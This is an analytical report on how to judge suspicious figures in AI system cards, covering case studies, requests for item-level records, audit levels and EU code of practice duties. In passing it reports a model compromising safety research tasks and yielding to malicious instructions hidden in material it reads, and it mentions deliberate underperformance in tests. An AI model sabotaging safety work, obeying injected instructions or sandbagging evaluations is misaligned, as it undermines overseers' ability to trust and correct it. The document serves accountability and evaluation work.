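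The GPT-5.6 card shows that an adjustment applied equally to every model can still change which one scores higher. OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores for length, on the grounds that long answers gain points without being more useful. It subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters, so its score falls from 64.2 to 50.9. GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged 1,764, so its score rises from 55.6 to 57.0. The adjustment moves GPT-5.6 Sol from 8.6 points behind GPT-5.1 to 6.1 points ahead.

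OpenAI's length adjustment was probably a defensible choice rather than a rule invented to sell a new product. OpenAI applied the same formula to all the models, had used such an adjustment in other recent system cards, and explained the reason. It also printed the unadjusted scores and lengths, so anyone can reproduce the result. Even with the adjustment, GPT-5.6 Sol remains slightly behind the original GPT-5, at 57.7. Readers who think patients benefit from longer answers can use the unadjusted scores.

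Another choice in the same card made deterioration easier to detect. OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with its predecessor on many kinds of harmful output, using a lenient test of statistical significance and no correction for the number of comparisons, which makes false alarms more likely. One of the two changes it found was an increase in prohibited sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. A developer trying to hide deterioration would have preferred a stricter test, under which that increase might not have been significant.

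### Recklessness

Recklessness lies between honest mistake and deliberate deception. A developer is reckless if it knows there is a serious risk that a figure is misleading and publishes it without checking it or warning readers, even if it doesn't want the figure to be wrong. Recklessness differs from carelessness in that somebody knew about the risk.

Suppose 14 of the 150 requests behind the invented refusal rate of 94.1% are missing because the automatic grader failed on long responses. If nobody noticed, the error was honest. Suppose instead an engineer had warned the manager a week before release that the grader was skipping long responses, which were often the harmful ones. The manager had a deadline and published the number anyway. That would be reckless, even if the model had refused all 14 requests. If the manager had read the transcripts, seen that the model had complied, and left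 those requests out, it would be deliberate bias.

A known defect is not a sign of recklessness if the developer describes it alongside the result. OpenAI knew that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench might be inflated, and said so. A misconfiguration led OpenAI to publish wrong HealthBench values with no warning, but nothing in the correction suggests that anyone knew about the fault at the time. Evidence of recklessness would be, for example, a bug report filed before publication, or a message in which a tester said the values looked wrong.

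Even a message warning of the fault can mislead. Large test programmes generate many warnings, most of them trivial, and the one that mattered is much easier to spot in hindsight. The engineer who understood the fault may also never have seen the card, and the person who wrote the card may never have heard about the fault. In that case no individual was reckless, although the company might reasonably be blamed for a process that kept them apart. Conversely, a company may avoid examining its own numbers so that it can say it didn't know.

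Reporting an error to a developer makes it easier to judge whether a later repeat is an innocent mistake. Once someone has shown the developer that its grader skips long responses, the developer can no longer plead ignorance if the same fault distorts its next system card. Anyone who reports an error should therefore keep a dated copy of the report.

### Twenty-three missing coding tasks

When OpenAI released GPT-4.1, it reported that the model had completed 54.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had left out 23 of the 500 tasks because their solutions would not run on its systems. It said so next to the result and added that counting all 23 as failures would lower the score to 52.1%. If the model had solved all 23, the score would have been 56.7%.

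The evidence mostly suggests that OpenAI left out 23 tasks because of a technical problem. The omission was still worth questioning, because leaving out difficult tasks would be an easy way to inflate a score. But OpenAI disclosed the omission and published the less flattering score itself. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, it also used 477 tasks for the later GPT-5, which suggests that it didn't pick a new set to suit each model. Anthropic used 489 tasks for one model and all 500 for later ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests, leaves out 16 for similar reasons. It found that doing so would change one model's score by only 0.1 points, though in principle the effect could be as large as 3.2.

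Because the tasks are public, an outsider can check whether the missing ones are unusually hard by looking at how other models do on them. Epoch AI did this for its own 16 missing tasks and found that 11 had already been solved by some model in at least one run.

The omission still matters for comparisons, because a lead of two or three points over a rival tested on all 500 tasks might come entirely from the missing 23. It would matter even more today than it did when models solved half the tasks. The best model on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* scored 97% in September 2026, which leaves only 15 tasks unsolved, so omitting 23 could now decide the ranking.

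### The Llama 4 variant on LMArena

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download, and promoted its high ranking on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Meta had earned that ranking with a different version from the one it released. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Meta acknowledged in fine print that it had used an "experimental chat version" that was "optimized for conversationality".

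LMArena responded, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. LMArena changed its policies, released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, and added the public version of the model to the site, where it ranked below several older models. A Meta spokesperson replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants".

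A mistake is a poor explanation here, since nobody builds and submits a customised model by accident. It is more plausible that Meta made an aggressive choice within loose rules. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised models, and that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta did not make clear that the result did not apply to the model people could download. In its reply, Meta explained why the variant existed, but not why it had used the variant's ranking to promote a different model.

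Stronger evidence came months later. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". If that is accurate, Meta chose its models by their results, and people there knew it.

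LeCun was in a position to hear what had happened, and his account fits the public record. But he has said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, and he was leaving, on bad terms with the new management, to start his own company. His statement makes deliberate bias considerably more likely but does not establish who decided what. Whether the bias was deliberate and who was responsible did not matter to someone choosing a model, because the ranking did not describe the model on offer either way. A careful reader could have worked that out from Meta's fine print within days.

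### Bad news under a reassuring headline

In the third case, nobody has claimed that the numbers in the safety disclosure were false. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Simula's summary, reports that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks in tests by the UK's AI security institute. Mythos 5 was also worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and at handling conversations about self-harm. Simula complains that Anthropic reported all this "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

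Simula found the results in Anthropic's card, so Anthropic plainly didn't suppress them. Their inclusion is weaker evidence against slanted presentation, because a company that expects most people to read only the summary can disclose a bad result elsewhere and lose little by it. Whether the presentation was slanted depends on how prominent one thinks the results should have been. That depends partly on the absolute rates, since "seven times more likely" could describe a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or one from 10% to 70%, and these would call for different headlines.

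Applying the same scrutiny to other developers gives mixed results. Simula found similar deterioration in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and considers the pattern common across the industry. It also credits Anthropic with saying more than its rivals about competing models and about test material that had leaked into the training data, but says Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about that material. A practice that is common across the industry can mislead readers just as badly as one developer's habit, but it makes it harder to argue that Anthropic set out to deceive them.

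Simula also says that several of Anthropic's best results depend on private testing methods or on settings that outsiders can't use. Outsiders can therefore neither confirm nor refute those results. This is a reason against relying on the figures, but it is very weak evidence of dishonesty, since there are commercial and security reasons for keeping some methods private.

Its most specific criticism was of a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. This affects how people read the scores, because users might get worse performance than the card reported and not know why. Anthropic later revised the card to describe a safeguard that switches to one of its Opus models instead, and removed wording that had set this safeguard apart from the others. The revision suggests that Anthropic was willing to change course, but finding out why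 it had first preferred a hidden safeguard would require records from the time of the decision.

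## Which records to ask for and how to read the answer

Published figures can rule out some explanations for an anomaly, but an analyst usually needs the developer's item-level records to choose among the rest. The best evidence of how much analysts can learn from such records comes from a medical journal.

### What summary figures leave out

John Carlisle had screened thousands of published trials for odd starting characteristics. From February 2017 he also checked every randomised trial submitted to the journal Anaesthesia, where he was an editor. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) gives the results for 526 trials. He found false data in 67 of the 153 trials for which he had a spreadsheet of individual patients (44%), but in only 6 of the 373 for which he had none (2%). The summary figures would not have exposed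 most of the false data, because in 61 of the 73 trials that contained it, the patients' average characteristics gave a p-value above 0.01, which few people would find alarming. A typical paper contained about ten averages to check, while the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells in which he could look for copied blocks and repeated sequences.

Having the data does not fully explain the gap between 44% and 2%. Until March 2019 the journal asked for spreadsheets mainly when a trial already looked suspicious, and it did so for 16 of 314 trials. It then began asking all authors from the seven countries that submitted the most trials. Carlisle's figures imply that in this later period he found false data in 59 of the 137 trials with spreadsheets (43%) and in 2 of the other 75, so prior suspicion of individual trials cannot explain the whole gap. But the countries were not a random sample, Carlisle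 knew where each trial came from, and he spent hours on some of the spreadsheets. He also counted incorrect calculations as false data, and the journal published two of the trials he had classed as false after their authors corrected what seemed to be minor, unintentional errors.

It is therefore wrong to treat 44% as a rate of fraud or to expect the same rate in AI. But the study does show that many serious faults in raw data can't be seen in the summary. One of the exceptions was a trial without a spreadsheet that reported 32 rates, all with even numerators, as if someone had counted each patient twice.

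A later study at the journal, *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2025), reports what trial teams sent when asked for their records. It covers 68 trials submitted between June 2023 and February 2024. Teams from 59 trials (87%) sent patient data, but only 24 (35%) clearly sent their analysis code. Of the nine teams that sent no data, one refused on ethical grounds, one wanted its paper accepted first, and one withdrew its submission. Six teams (9%) found errors in their own manuscripts after the request, before anyone else had checked anything, so simply asking for records can produce a correction. However, these teams wanted the journal to publish their work, and an outsider who writes to an AI developer has no such leverage.

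### What should be public already

A critic should start with information that the developer ought to have published anyway. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Among other things, it asks the developer to state for each test:

- how many items the model attempted, how many the full test contains, and how the developer chose any subset;
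- who or what graded the answers, and whether anyone compared an automatic grader with human graders;
- which version of the model it tested, with which safeguards and elicitation methods;
- how many runs it made, and how uncertain the result is;
- the results under major alternative conditions, or a statement that it tried none;
- whether it set its score thresholds before or after the test.

If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can give it to an independent party, who vouches for it in the document. The standard covers only the reporting, so a developer can meet it with a badly designed test.

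In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined three documents from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These were among the most detailed at the time, yet none included an example question, fully described the elicitation, or specified which results would have overturned its conclusions. A missing setting is therefore worth asking the developer about, but it is little reason for suspicion.

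### Nine records to request

The critic should first ask the developer to keep every file from the test. It would also help if the developer published a hash of the logs, a short code computed from them that would no longer match if anyone changed them later. The hash would not prove that the logs were genuine to begin with.

The records below are roughly in order of how easy they are to provide.

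| Record | What it can confirm | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The count behind the figure | A typing or rounding error, if the count gives a different percentage | An arithmetical error, if the count gives the printed percentage |
| 2. The number of runs and the method of averaging | Repetition that the developer forgot to mention | Missing items, if runs multiplied by questions equals the total |
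| 3. The exclusion log, with reasons and times | A technical fault that someone recorded when it happened | Deletion of failures, if the same rule also removed successes |
| 4. The score for every item, including excluded ones | A faulty calculation, or exclusions that raised the score | A material effect of the exclusions, if the score barely changes without them |
| 5. The transcripts | Wrong grading, cheating by the model, or refusals that look like inability | A grading fault, if independent readers agree with the scores |
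| 6. The grader's version and instructions | A change of grader between two models | The grader as the cause of a difference, if it marked both models the same way |
| 7. The model snapshot | A test of a different version from the released one | Substitution of another model |
| 8. The evaluation plan, with its date | A departure from the plan | A setting chosen after the result, if the plan is specific and the date is genuine |
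| 9. Every other configuration tried | Publication of the most convenient result | Favourable selection, if the other valid results were no worse for the developer |

A developer can answer the first two requests with only a few numbers, and those may resolve the question. The last two requests are the most directly relevant to motive but the hardest to verify.

A plan may still leave the important choices open, so having one is not enough. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) examined 209 trials submitted to *Anaesthesia*. Of these, 195 had been registered in advance, but only 11 had an adequate analysis plan. Similarly, an AI developer that planned only to "measure refusals on 150 requests" could invent an exclusion rule afterwards. The plan would be much better evidence if it specified the rule and the developer published the plan's hash before the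 test.

The reporting template by Reuel and colleagues includes a question about whether the developer tested earlier versions of the model without reporting the results. The developer can easily leave test runs out of its answer, but an inspector could find them by comparing the answer with the company's records of computing jobs.

### Applying the list to the 94.1% refusal rate

In the invented example, a developer reported that its model refused 94.1% of 150 harmful prompts. Suppose a critic sends that developer the first request. If the developer replies that the model refused 142 prompts, or 94.7%, the published figure was a typing error, which the log can confirm. If it replies that the model refused 706 out of 750, the critic need only ask whether the developer had planned five runs.

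If the count was 128 out of 136, the critic should ask for the exclusion log and the 14 missing transcripts, which someone could read in an afternoon. The transcripts would show where the true rate lies between 85.3% and 94.7%, and the log would help explain why the items are missing. If the developer's stated rule was to drop any response the automatic grader failed to score, the critic can check whether other unscored responses are still among the 136, counted as refusals. If they are, the developer did not apply its rule consistently, and the critic has a reason to ask for the plan and the edit history.

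*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example, a claim that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts. The paper would require the prompts, the grading procedure, the model version and the scoring rubric. Someone could repeat the test with these, but explaining the impossible percentage also requires the number of runs and the exclusions.

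### When to rerun the test

An outside evaluator can also run the test again. This is better than asking for records when the developer has lost them or the critic doubts that they are genuine. Authenticity is a bigger problem in AI than in medicine, because a developer can generate convincing transcripts by putting the requests to the model again and keeping only the refusals. A rerun is also the best way to find out how the current model behaves, which is often what a customer needs to know.

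Rerunning a test in a different format can show that the original result depended on the format. OpenAI reported that its models o3 and o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which they had to pick one correct answer per question. According to Reed and colleagues, SecureBio later used a harder format that required the models to identify all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format may have masked a real improvement in a dangerous ability. But SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder format after OpenAI had released its document, so the rerun isn't evidence that OpenAI chose the easier format to hide anything.

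Rerunning a test is too imprecise to check some anomalies. In one run of 150 requests, chance can move a refusal rate by up to about four to six percentage points either way. A rerun can therefore usually distinguish a rate of 85% from one of 95%, but it cannot show whether the model originally refused 141 requests or 142.

A different result may also mean only that the model has changed. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) stresses that replication requires continued access to the same version, even after the developer has replaced it. The evaluator also needs the original settings, because a different prompt or answer-length limit could cause a discrepancy. Time is often short as well. The EU code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but outside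 evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A rerun also cannot reveal intent. If a developer tried ten settings and published the best one, the reported score may be accurate, and a rerun with that setting would then match it.

### Good reasons to withhold records, and ways round them

Some records are dangerous to publish. Charnock and colleagues point out that transcripts may contain details of specific pathogens or weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Hacking tests can produce working attack code. Developers also have trade secrets to protect, such as the software that connects a model to its tools. Transcripts may include personal data. Publishing a test's questions could spoil it for future use, because later models might learn the answers in training.

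*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, divides information from biological tests into three tiers. The main findings and the study's limitations go to the public, in-depth methods go to trusted networks, and private data sets and specific vulnerabilities stay private. This division seems reasonable. It would protect most of the transcripts in a biology test, but it gives a developer no reason to withhold the number of runs or excluded items, since those counts would not help anyone build a weapon.

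If the records themselves are sensitive, there are several ways to check them:

- **Redaction.** The developer removes the dangerous passages but leaves the item numbers, scores and dates.
- **On-site inspection.** A reader examines the transcripts in the developer's offices, or on a device that the developer monitors, and takes no copies.
- **A trusted auditor.** An independent body sees everything under a confidentiality agreement and publishes its conclusion.
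- **Sampling.** The auditor picks items at random and sees only those.

A sample should come from the full list of questions. In the invented example, a random sample of 20 from all 150 requests has an 88% chance of including at least one of the 14 missing ones, while a sample from the 136 that remain in the count cannot include any.

### What different levels of access can establish

Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest, the developer might only answer yes or no to questions about its internal results. For example, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. At the middle level, the evaluator learns the method, the sample size and the uncertainty. At the highest, it receives full internal reports and transcripts, and full access to the model's internal workings. Checking a refusal rate doesn't require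 access to the internal workings, so a developer could reasonably provide the transcripts without that access.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The levels describe how much confidence an audit provides, particularly whether it could detect deception.

| Level | What auditors would have | What they could detect | What they could miss |
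|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks or months with one system, and some internal documents | Obvious gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months, with samples of test logs, decision records and staff interviews | Carelessness, and selection of favourable results | Sophisticated fraud, and problems outside the samples |
| 3. High | Years, with access to all systems and internal messages about safety | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
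| 4. Very high | Continuous access, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the first level of audit was achievable immediately, and they expected the second to become feasible within months. They called the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible for now. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit $1 million or more.

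A second-level audit would include repeating a sample of the company's own tests. A full audit would be excessive for one odd percentage, but an auditor could repeat the disputed test alone. This would help greatly to establish whether the number is reliable, and might show that the developer had picked a convenient result. It would be much less useful if the company had falsified its logs, because auditors at this level assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

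### How to read the answer

When a developer supplies everything, the critic should first check that the records reproduce the published figure. If they do, the arithmetic is right, but the records may still be false, which is easy to miss. Carlisle missed repeated sequences of numbers when he first inspected one trial's spreadsheet and noticed them only at the paper's fourth revision. The authors then explained that a medical student had made the data up. He also found that three trials by the same authors shared some patients, with details such as age and weight changed. This became apparent only when he looked at the three spreadsheets together. A critic with records for two models should likewise look for transcripts that appear in both.

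Partial answers are common and often innocent. Many of Bramley's authors sent their data without their code, perhaps because they lacked the technical skill to supply it. The critic should check whether the stated reason fits the missing part. A developer that withholds biology transcripts but provides the number of runs and the exclusion log, and offers on-site inspection, has been reasonably open. If a developer cites biological hazards to avoid giving the number of runs, it has not explained the omission, and the critic should ask again for that number alone.

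A developer's silence is weak evidence of motive, because companies ignore many letters from strangers. Suppose, using invented figures, that developers ignore 60% of such letters after an honest mistake and 90% after deliberate misreporting. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5. If honest error was 21 times as probable as deliberate misreporting after the flag, as in the earlier worked example, it is still 14 times as probable after the silence. The critic can fairly say that the number remains unexplained and that nobody should rely on it for a decision where an error would matter.

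An explicit refusal is more informative, especially if the developer also rejects confidential review. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as auditors do in other fields. Such an inference is easier to justify about the number than about the company's honesty. Vishwarupe and colleagues sensibly suggest that if nobody can review the evidence even in confidence, the claim may serve as background but cannot support a conclusion that a model is below a danger threshold. This applies even if the developer has an excellent reason for secrecy, because the reason does not make the number more accurate.

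If the records no longer exist, the critic should find out when they were deleted. Routine deletion before anyone raised a question suggests poor record-keeping. Deletion after the developer received the flag is much more serious, and the federal rules on research misconduct treat knowingly destroying records in similar circumstances as evidence of misconduct. If 1% of honest developers and 20% of dishonest ones would delete the logs at that point (again invented figures), the likelihood ratio is 20, and odds of 21 to 1 in favour of honest error fall to about even. In both cases the published number is no longer supported by records, and the developer will have to run the test again.

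## What a developer that signed the EU code should do about a flag

A developer that receives a flag has to decide what to do about the flagged number and which records to hand over. If it signed the EU's code of practice, it has already made promises about how it will test its most advanced models and report the results. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories.

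According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the EU's AI Act legally requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The code is voluntary and, according to the European Commission, "does not impose obligations" of its own. A signatory that breaks a promise in the code has therefore not automatically broken the law, but it will find compliance with the Act harder to prove.

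### Which promises a flag could engage

The code's promises about dangerous capabilities are in its Safety and Security chapter. The chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the AI Act's rules on systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The chapter does not mention statistical anomalies or include a procedure for answering a reader who reports one, but several of its measures could still apply.

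Appendix 3.1 of the European Commission's code requires signatories' evaluations to be rigorous. The results must be as accurate as possible within the test (internal validity) and a good guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere (external validity). Someone with the same data, code and settings must also be able to reproduce them. An impossible percentage casts doubt on the accuracy of the result, or at least on whether anyone could reproduce it from the developer's description. The chapter gives large samples, repeated runs and detailed inspection of transcripts as examples of ways to demonstrate internal validity.

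Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation. Signatories must match what realistic misusers could get out of the model, test it with tools like those its users are expected to have, and minimise the risk that it deliberately underperforms. If a critic shows that the testers used weaker tools than ordinary customers get, the developer may have breached the code even if the published score is arithmetically correct.

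Measure 7.6 is the most important provision for a flag. Signatories must update their Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" their justification for accepting the model's risks. One listed example is a development suggesting that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate. An impossible percentage would seldom be enough on its own to require an update, but a recount that puts the refusal rate below the developer's release standard could easily be.

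The chapter does not define "materially", so whether a correction requires an update depends largely on what the developer wrote beforehand. Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and under Measure 7.6 it is a ground for an update if one of them occurs. A developer that had listed "a refusal rate below 90%" could hardly dispute that a corrected rate of 87% requires an update, but one that had written only "a significant loss of safeguard effectiveness" could argue at length about whether 87% qualifies.

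Other measures concern the people who might find or check an error. Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must have both their own staff and independent external evaluators test the model. They may skip the external testing if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. After release, Measure 3.5 requires them to give some outside evaluators free access to the model, unless it is at least as safe as an earlier one. Signatories may not retaliate against these evaluators for publishing their findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules, and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These protections would cover an evaluator who reran a test and got a different number, but not a reader who spotted an impossible percentage without testing the model.

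An employee may also notice the problem. Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture". The chapter's examples of this include staff who feel comfortable raising concerns, yearly reminders of the whistleblower policy, and no retaliation against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. Because these are examples, a company could argue that it meets the measure even if one is missing. The retaliation example also covers only reports to the authorities, so it would not help an engineer who told a journalist that the grader was skipping long responses, though whistleblower law might.

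### Six steps

The table separates the steps signatories have promised to take from those that are only advisable. The AI Act does not spell out any of them. The format for corrections adapts a proposal in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI developers revise their safety policies.

| Step | What signatories have promised | What goes beyond the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Acknowledge the flag | To gather information after release about whether the model's risks are acceptable (Measure 3.5) | A reply to the critic within a few days (inference) |
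| 2. Preserve the records | To keep a detailed description of each evaluation and its results for at least 10 years after release (Measure 10.1) | Copies of the item-level records, made before anyone questions the test team (research-integrity practice) |
| 3. Recompute the figure | To make someone responsible for assuring the board, or a similar body, that risk management is adequate (Measure 8.1) | A recount by people outside the evaluation team (inference) |
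| 4. Test the risk conclusion | To include a safety margin when judging whether risks are acceptable (Measure 4.1) | A fresh judgement using the worst plausible value (inference) |
| 5. Publish a correction | To publish summaries of Model Reports and their updates where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks (Measure 10.2) | A dated entry with the old value, the new value and the cause (adapted from Zhu) |
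| 6. Notify the AI Office | To update the Model Report if the justification is materially undermined (Measure 7.6), and share the update within five business days of approving it (Measure 7.7) | A warning before the new risk assessment is finished (inference) |

The first reply can be short. It should confirm which figure is in question, name a contact and give a date for a fuller answer. The developer should not offer an explanation before someone has checked the log, because a wrong guess will later look evasive.

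The promise to keep records covers a detailed description of an evaluation, but not necessarily its transcripts. The AI Office can ask for additional random samples of inputs and outputs, which a signatory can't reliably supply if it has deleted the transcripts. It would be safest to keep the item-level records for the same ten years.

The chapter does not assign the recount to anyone, but the natural choice is the person responsible for risk assurance, often with support from an internal audit team. Measure 8.1 is hard enough to interpret that the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for it. Whoever does the recount should start from the transcripts and write new code, because rerunning the original script would reproduce any fault in it.

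The signatory should also look for the same fault in other results. It can skip some of the code's requirements for a new model if that model is at least as safe as an older "safe reference model". If a wrong number undermines the case for the older model, the new model may lose its exemption. The signatory then has six months to find another reference model or meet the full requirements for the new model.

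The fourth step can begin before the recount is complete. In the invented example of a 94.1% refusal rate on 150 requests, suppose that 14 requests are missing and that the model refused 128 of the other 136. If the release standard is 90%, the model passes only with at least 135 refusals, which would have to include seven of the missing 14. With a safety margin of two percentage points, it needs 138 refusals, including ten of the 14. Until someone has read the transcripts, the developer should assume that the model refused none of the 14, for a rate of 85.3%, when deciding whether to add temporary safeguards.

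If the model is already on the market, data on how people use it can provide a second check. The AI Office told signatories at a meeting on 17 July 2026 that monitoring after release can include analysis of actual use, according to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. A corrected test score of 94.7% should not reassure anyone if the model often answers harmful requests in real conversations.

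### A typing slip and an error that crosses a threshold

Suppose the log contains 142 refusals out of 150 requests, but someone typed 94.1% instead of 94.7%. The risk conclusion is unaffected, so Measure 7.6 does not apply. The developer can correct the system card the same day and add a note: "We printed a refusal rate of 94.1% because of a typing error. The correct figure is 94.7% (142 of 150 requests). This does not affect our risk conclusions." The Model Report may contain the same mistake. The chapter does not clearly require the developer to correct it immediately, though doing so would be easy. Otherwise the correction can wait for the next routine update, which signatories normally owe the AI Office at least every six months for their most capable models.

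Now suppose the automatic grader dropped 14 long responses, and the model had complied with 11 of those requests. The correct rate is 131 out of 150, or 87.3%, so the model has failed the 90% standard. If the risks are no longer acceptable, the developer must add safeguards and reassess the model, as it would before a release, and may have to recall it in the meantime. It can reuse the parts of the earlier assessment that are still sound. If the recount shows that the testers broke the company's own safety framework, the developer may also have to assess how well it is following the framework and plan how to prevent a repeat.

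Under the code, signatories should complete an update within "a reasonable amount of time", then share it within five business days of approving it. A slow approval process could therefore keep the AI Office uninformed for weeks without breaching a fixed deadline. A responsible developer would warn the AI Office as soon as the recount put the rate below 90%, and tighten the safeguards without waiting for the formal update. It should also withdraw the old figure from the public card at once. If the details would help attackers, for instance by revealing that requests for long answers get past the safeguards, it can withhold them until it has fixed the weakness.

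Many errors fall between these two cases because the decision depends on several tests. The developer may conclude, perhaps correctly, that the other evidence is still strong enough. It should identify that evidence and say whether it was available at the time of the original decision. It should also tell readers if no plausible value of a published score could have changed the conclusion, because such a score was never much of a safeguard.

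Past errors should also affect later decisions. Under Measure 4.1, the safety margin must account for uncertainties in risk assessment, and the measure gives the historical accuracy of similar assessments as an example. A developer whose reported refusal rates have twice proved several points too high should leave a larger margin next time.

### Why corrections need a visible history

Changing a number on a web page corrects it for new readers, but people who relied on the old number will not know it changed. The best evidence on how well developers explain their revisions is about their safety frameworks, which are their policies for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to train or release.

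Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with the companies' own accounts of what they had changed, and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected one of six things, such as the commitment's scope, the threshold that triggered it or the strength of the obligation. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

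Companies had published an account for eight of the twelve pairs. They clearly identified 140 (36%) of the 392 material changes in those eight. For another 134 (34%), they named the commitment or its general type but did not explain the change, and they did not mention the remaining 118 (30%). The other four pairs all came from xAI, which had published no account.

Leaving aside newly added commitments, 75% of the material changes in the twelve pairs weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The accounts did not clearly identify 70% of these, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research had referred to acceleration "e.g. 2x" from 2020–2024 rates. The company removed the figure and the dates while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Zhu also found nine cases in which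 a company replaced a file without giving it a new version label, and two of these replacements contained material changes.

Longer explanations did not help much. Explanations with more separate items tended to leave less out, but eight pairs are too few to be confident about this. In one of Anthropic's revisions, a marked-up copy showed all five material changes, but the prose explanations published with it left two unclear.

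These percentages are quite uncertain. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the independent checks, while Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled disagreements. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether an account clearly identified a change or only named its general type. They agreed with Zhu much more often about which changes the accounts left out entirely, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the combined 64%. Zhu does not claim that the companies meant to hide anything. The study also excluded system cards, and developers may explain corrections to test results better or worse than they explain the changes it covered.

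Changelog entries about corrected numbers could easily have the same weakness that Zhu found in framework changelogs. Under the code, an updated Model Report must include a changelog describing "how and why" the developer changed it, with a version number and a date. An entry such as "Updated safeguard results after a grading fault" arguably meets that requirement without revealing that a refusal rate fell from 94.1% to 87.3%. The changelog goes to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

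Zhu recommends a legal duty to list every material change to a framework, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Changes to test results would be easier to list, because each has an obvious old and new value. Each entry should give both values, the counts behind them, the date, the cause and any effect on the risk conclusion. The developer should also keep the earlier version online. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of a compliance document while leaving its changelog up, so readers can see what the company says it changed but can't confirm it.

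Keeping a complete history instead of overwriting mistakes would also let readers see which way a developer's errors tend to go.

### The risk of being sued

Company lawyers may object that a public correction invites litigation. Customers, investors or people harmed by the model could quote it as evidence that the company had published a false safety figure. Signatories to the code recognise that reporting a serious incident is "not an admission of wrongdoing", but the code contains no similar statement about correcting a test result. A wrong refusal rate is not in itself a serious incident, which typically involves actual harm such as a death or a major cybersecurity breach.

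The objection has some force, but leaving the number uncorrected can be riskier. If someone relies on the figure after the company has received the flag, an honest typo could look like recklessness. A signatory must also tell the AI Office about an error that materially undermines its risk justification, so a written record will exist whatever the company tells the public.

A correction can reduce the danger by giving the old number, the new number and the technical cause without saying who was to blame. If the cause is unknown, or looks as if it might be deliberate, the developer can publish the corrected figure first and explain the cause later. Lawyers can reasonably review the text, but they should not be able to keep a number online that the company knows is wrong.

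### What signing changes

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, but that is the relevant one here, so xAI has made the same promises about safety tests as OpenAI or Anthropic. The comparison below draws on the code and the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
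|---|---|---|
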